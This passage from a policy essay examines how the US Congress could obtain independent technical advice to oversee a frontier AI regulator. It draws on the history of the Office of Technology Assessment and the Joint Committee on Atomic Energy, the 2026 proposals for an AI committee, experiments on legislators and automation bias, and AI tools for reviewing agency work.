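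A full assessment took one to two years. OTA had about 200 staff, and 58% of its researchers had doctorates. For each major study it assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, who met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA deliberately chose people with different views and did not ask them to agree. After internal and outside review, the director approved the report and the board authorised its release. The committee that had requested the report received the full text, every member of Congress received a summary, and OTA then published the report.

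OTA usually left the policy judgement to members. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, each assessment offered several policy options. OTA's staff still influenced the outcome by choosing which options to list, but a panel of people who disagreed with each other would probably have noticed if an important one was missing. The board helped guard against partisan studies, but it also gave politicians a chance to stop studies they disliked.

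OTA's work on lie detectors shows what this could achieve. In 1983 the Reagan administration planned to use polygraph tests much more widely on federal employees, partly to find people who leaked secrets. A House committee asked OTA to review the research. OTA found some evidence that polygraphs could help investigate specific crimes, but very little that they worked for screening employees. Reagan suspended the plan early in 1984, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. Members of both parties had disliked the plan anyway, so OTA's review was only part of the reason for these outcomes. But Congress could now give an informed reply if the administration claimed that the science supported its plan.

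#### Why Congress closed it

OTA produced about 750 publications, or more than 30 a year, though according to Physics Today these included background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994, promising to shrink government starting with Congress itself, and stopped funding OTA in 1995. Critics said that it was slow and that other bodies did similar work. Closing it saved only $22 million a year from a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion, but few voters had heard of the agency.

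Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 it had published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on Reagan's plan for a space-based defence against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was so remote that it should not be the basis of national policy. This combined a technical judgement about whether the technology was likely to work with a policy judgement about whether to act on a remote chance. Somebody who feared a nuclear attack enough might think that chance worth the money, so supporters of the programme could object to the paper without finding any mistake in its physics. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives in particular still have doubts about OTA's political baggage and whether its model suits Congress today.

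An AI office would face this problem constantly. Members who disagreed with its staff could fairly complain if the staff wrote that a developer's model was too dangerous to release, but they would have to dispute the evidence if the staff wrote that the developer's tests would miss half of the dangerous abilities.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive and update it three years ago, according to Asterisk. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent today would cost about $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. That would pay for independent advice on every technology, and is about twice the $48.5 million that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying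 last year, though much of Google's and Meta's spending went on subjects other than AI.

OTA's biggest weakness was that it was slow. If a committee had asked for a full assessment when the House discussion draft on AI came out in June 2026, it might have received the report one to two years later. The FRONTIER Act would give the new regulator 180 days to write its main rules. A revived office would need to produce much shorter studies and update them often. It might keep full assessments for questions that change slowly, such as how to value a life in a risk assessment.

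### What legislatures have now

Some of OTA's work has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2018 Congress arranged for the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that studies how government works, to examine the science advice its members receive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the academy recommended strengthening existing support services and adding a small science adviser's office. The academy did not assess whether to reopen OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's abilities since 2002. It also found a "modest gap" in helping members reach leading specialists, according to the American Institute of Physics. Staff wanted a standing list of experts instead of relying on each office's own contacts.

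GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year, according to John Sargent's Congressional Research Service report. In 2019 it created a dedicated science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. Transformer reports that the team now has more than 100 staff. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

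So far, members seem to have asked GAO mostly about the law and about government's own use of AI. In February 2026, Jay Obernolte and another House Republican asked it to review federal and state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations* (2026). The House draft that Obernolte released with Lori Trahan in June would have had GAO study how federal agencies adopt AI and which rules burden the industry, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Neither these studies nor GAO's yearly reports on verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would require it to check whether the tests of frontier models measure what they are supposed to. A committee chair could request that now, without a new law. GAO has a legal right to most agency records, although intelligence agencies have often resisted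 its requests. It would have less power to obtain a developer's data.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, mainly writes short briefings. The European Parliament has a panel of members, known as STOA, that commissions longer studies.

| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (US, until 1995) | Committees asked; a board of members decided | Its own staff, with outside panels | Long assessment with policy options |
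| GAO (US) | Mostly committees and statutes | Its own staff | Audit report or technology assessment |
| POST (UK) | A board that includes MPs and peers | Advisers and visiting doctoral students | Briefing of about four pages |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members from several committees | Mostly outside researchers | Study with policy options |

POST's briefings suit MPs who have a debate next week and need to know what is in dispute. Outside specialists review them, and POST does not recommend policies. But MPs could not learn from a four-page summary of published research whether the AI Security Institute had tested a particular model properly. STOA can go deeper, but its outside researchers usually have no better access to developers' data than other academics. Such bodies can be fast. The German parliament's technology assessment office published its study of generative AI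 six months after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Transformer.

#### Borrowed specialists

Members of Congress also get technical help from fellows. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and in federal agencies. These programs are quick to set up, and a fellow can sit next to the aide drafting the bill, which OTA's staff could not do from a separate office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer that aides often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

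Critics say that many of the fellowships have links to the technology industry. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, these links matter most if all of a member's other advisers lean the same way. A fellow with ties to a developer could be useful to a member who already hears from the developer's critics. Fellows also usually leave after a year or two, so one who helps to write a threshold into a bill in 2027 probably won't be there when the regulator first proposes to change it. Kosar thinks fellowships do good overall, but asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself.

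### A committee with a right to know

Even good specialists can do little if an agency withholds the facts. Congress tried to prevent this after the Second World War by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons and later licensed reactors, was legally required to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. Members therefore had access to the files as well as the right to ask questions, as Max Weber had wanted for the German parliament.

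The committee was also unusually powerful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it had exclusive control of all bills on civilian and military nuclear power, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the floor. Because its members came from both chambers, they could take the same bill to each and then help settle any differences between the two versions. These powers gave the commission good reason to listen to the committee.

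Critics accused the committee of becoming the nuclear industry's promoter. It pressed the commission to develop reactors faster, and in 1957 it got Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Several leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, including Henry Jackson of Washington and Clinton Anderson of New Mexico. The Act alone doesn't prove the charge, since insurers would not cover the full risk and any Congress that wanted private reactors would have had to address that. The committee's monopoly is more worrying. Members of Congress who doubted that reactors were safe had no other committee to turn to, and most could not see the secret evidence, so they had to defer to 18 colleagues, most of whom had chosen to work on nuclear power because they wanted more of it.

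Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the same officials had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, but the 1977 statute preserved the best part of the arrangement by requiring the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the ordinary committees responsible for their work "fully and currently informed". Congress can therefore give its members a strong right to information without giving one committee a monopoly on it.

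The same words appear in the law on intelligence oversight, which requires the President to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities. It isn't clear whether this duty covers the National Security Agency's tests of commercial AI models. Trahan could settle the question in her revised bill by extending the duty to every federal test of a frontier model. She could also give the committees that handle AI the same access. Members whose staff lack security clearance would still struggle to use that access, so the committees would also need a few cleared specialists.

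### The 2026 proposals for an AI committee

Several Democrats want a new committee for AI. Their plans differ mainly in how much of the existing committees' work it would take over.

| Proposed by | Form | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ruben Gallego | Senate select committee | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, recommend legislation |
| Senator Ben Ray Luján | Senate select committee | Bring in experts, hold hearings, coordinate existing committees |
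| Senator John Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Bring the Senate's discussions of AI together |
| Senator Chris Van Hollen | Joint committee | Develop legislation while existing committees do the oversight |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select committee | Address AI that automates AI research |

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Senate leaders on 9 September to urge them to establish a bipartisan select committee, with leadership shared between the parties (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). He wrote after a researcher left Anthropic and warned publicly about a race to build AI systems that can improve themselves. On 24 September, Luján proposed a select committee on AI that would "complement, not displace" the existing committees, though his letter did not specify its membership or detailed jurisdiction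 (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argued that informal groups had helped members learn about AI but could not carry out sustained oversight. Van Hollen would also reopen OTA (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats automated AI research as urgent enough to need decisive action from Congress.

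Gallego's committee would come closest to giving members what they currently lack, because it could compel developers and officials to produce documents. But it could only recommend legislation, so other committees would have to take up its ideas. This makes it less likely to become a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but also easier to ignore. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, previous AI working groups got no further than basic proposals and road maps.

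President Trump cannot stop any of these committees, because each chamber decides its own structure and the two can agree to set up a joint committee. The chairs of existing committees are the more serious obstacle, because they would have to share responsibility for AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports their reactions. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea.

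Cruz has a point, even though committee chairs have an interest in keeping their territory. The Commerce Committee already has staff who know the subject and members who have negotiated over it. A new committee would spend its first months hiring while the FRONTIER Act, or something like it, moved through the existing ones. The history of other joint committees isn't encouraging either. In 2004, when the September 11 commission suggested a joint committee on intelligence modelled on the atomic energy one, a senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call that nobody wanted to serve on such panels (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). The aide also doubted that the atomic energy committee had been very effective, which is hard to reconcile with its exclusive control over nuclear legislation. According to Roll Call, the remaining joint committees, on taxation and the economy,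 have almost no role in legislating.

The chairs seem to be winning in the Senate. Van Hollen ran for Democratic leader partly on his AI plan and lost to Chuck Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Schumer's spokeswoman had said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs. In September, House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), decisions on select committees are expected to appear in the rules members adopt in January. Even if the chairs keep control of AI bills, a select committee with subpoena power and a technical staff could help all of them, as long as it had to share its findings.

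### Does information change what members do?

New experts are worth paying for only if members act on what they learn. Whether they do is hard to tell from ordinary records, because members who attend briefings on a subject usually care about it already. The political scientist Adam Zelizer avoided this problem with an experiment in a US state legislature, described in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). The experiment randomly assigned legislators to briefings on particular bills, so the briefed and unbriefed groups for each bill were alike on average. Legislators briefed on a bill were more likely to cosponsor it. In a 2019 paper, Zelizer found that the information also influenced colleagues who had not received it, because legislators take cues from each other. A congressional AI office might therefore affect many votes by briefing a few members whom the others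 trust.

Other experiments had similar results. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's 70 representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and three other economists told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

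These were fairly easy cases. Tax reminders are cheap and few people lobby against them, and cosponsoring a bill commits a legislator to much less than voting against party leaders. A lower coverage threshold would cost some developers a great deal, and they would tell members so. Menashi and Epstein argue that members get more credit from a hostile hearing than from a good statute. If so, members may use better information mainly to ask better questions at televised hearings.

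The experiments also don't show that legislators can recognise bad information. Zelizer's briefings influenced members, but a misleading briefing from someone they trusted might have influenced them just as much. OpenAI and Anthropic may have similar influence when they brief congressional staff. Members' reliance on sources they trust makes an independent source more valuable, but it also means they could defer to their own experts as readily as they once deferred to the agency's. A congressional office should therefore publish its reasoning and any disagreement among its staff, just as a regulator should.

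### AI tools for checking an agency

Congress may soon be able to get much of this help from AI. In his history of American agencies, Caputo argues that AI tools could make it easy for overseers to read and understand an agency's technical work. A committee aide could ask such a tool which assumptions a proposed threshold depends on, or whether the regulator answered the strongest objection among thousands of public comments. Congress and the courts could then examine an agency's reasons instead of just confirming that the agency documented them.

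Agencies use AI themselves, which gives overseers something else to check. By April 2026, agencies had reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 as high-impact. Caputo proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on every AI system they used in reaching a decision, recording its purpose, the version used, and how they had tested and monitored it. If an important change to a system amounted to changing the rule it applied, the change would require a new public procedure. Judges would defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

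Suppose an AI regulator receives 10,000 incident reports a year and uses a model to select the ones its staff should read. The model selects 500, but after a routine update from the supplier it selects 200. The regulator's written rules haven't changed, yet its staff now read 300 fewer reports. Under Caputo's proposal, the regulator would have to treat a change this large as a change of policy. Someone would still have to decide how large a change triggers this requirement. If every small update required public comment, an agency might keep using an outdated model to avoid the process.

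Deferring to audits is riskier. It could save a lot of time, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, but a system can pass on average and still fail badly in a few important cases. Whoever writes the audit standard decides which failures count, and that is again a policy judgement. In his earlier paper, Caputo suggested that people should keep close control of some decisions, such as critical risk thresholds, because of what they mean for human life. Setting audit standards for a frontier AI regulator is probably another such decision.

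#### Deferring to the tool

People who use an AI tool may stop checking what it tells them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for this "automation bias" with three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction about the teachers and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from an expert. The other two experiments, with 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

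In the second experiment, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not do this, but the researchers tested them soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful.

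Later studies suggest that people's trust in AI advice depends a good deal on their knowledge and prior opinions. Friso Selten and two colleagues (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their own judgement, and adding explanations did not increase their trust. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Members of Congress who have had a few briefings and use a chatbot every day may well be in the middle group.

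None of these experiments tested legislators or their aides, and the advice they used was much simpler than what a current AI model can produce. A member who asks a model to assess a regulator's rule gets several fluent pages and can keep asking until they get an answer they like. Partisan staff might be selective in much the same way as the police officers, relying on a tool when it criticises the other side's officials and ignoring it when it supports them.

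Aides can sometimes rely on a good tool and lose little. Suppose an agency's record contains ten serious faults, of which an aide working alone finds five and a tool finds nine. An aide who relies entirely on the tool finds nine, and would find only half a fault more on average by also reading the record independently. But the agency may have used the same model to write and check its record, in which case the remaining faults are mostly ones the model cannot detect. If the tool then finds only three of ten, an aide who relies entirely on it also finds three, while one who also reads the record independently finds six or seven. Congress would do well to use a different model from the agency's, and to plant a few faults in old records from time to time to test whether its staff still notice them.

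A legislature that uses AI tools also has to consider who makes them, because the strongest models come from the companies that a frontier AI regulator would supervise. A committee that used Anthropic's model to review a rule about Anthropic would be relying on a tool that the company had trained and could update at any time. It could put the same questions to a competitor's model and compare the answers, but competitors often want the same thing from a regulator. Where they do, the committee would still need someone on its own staff who could read the rule and the test results.
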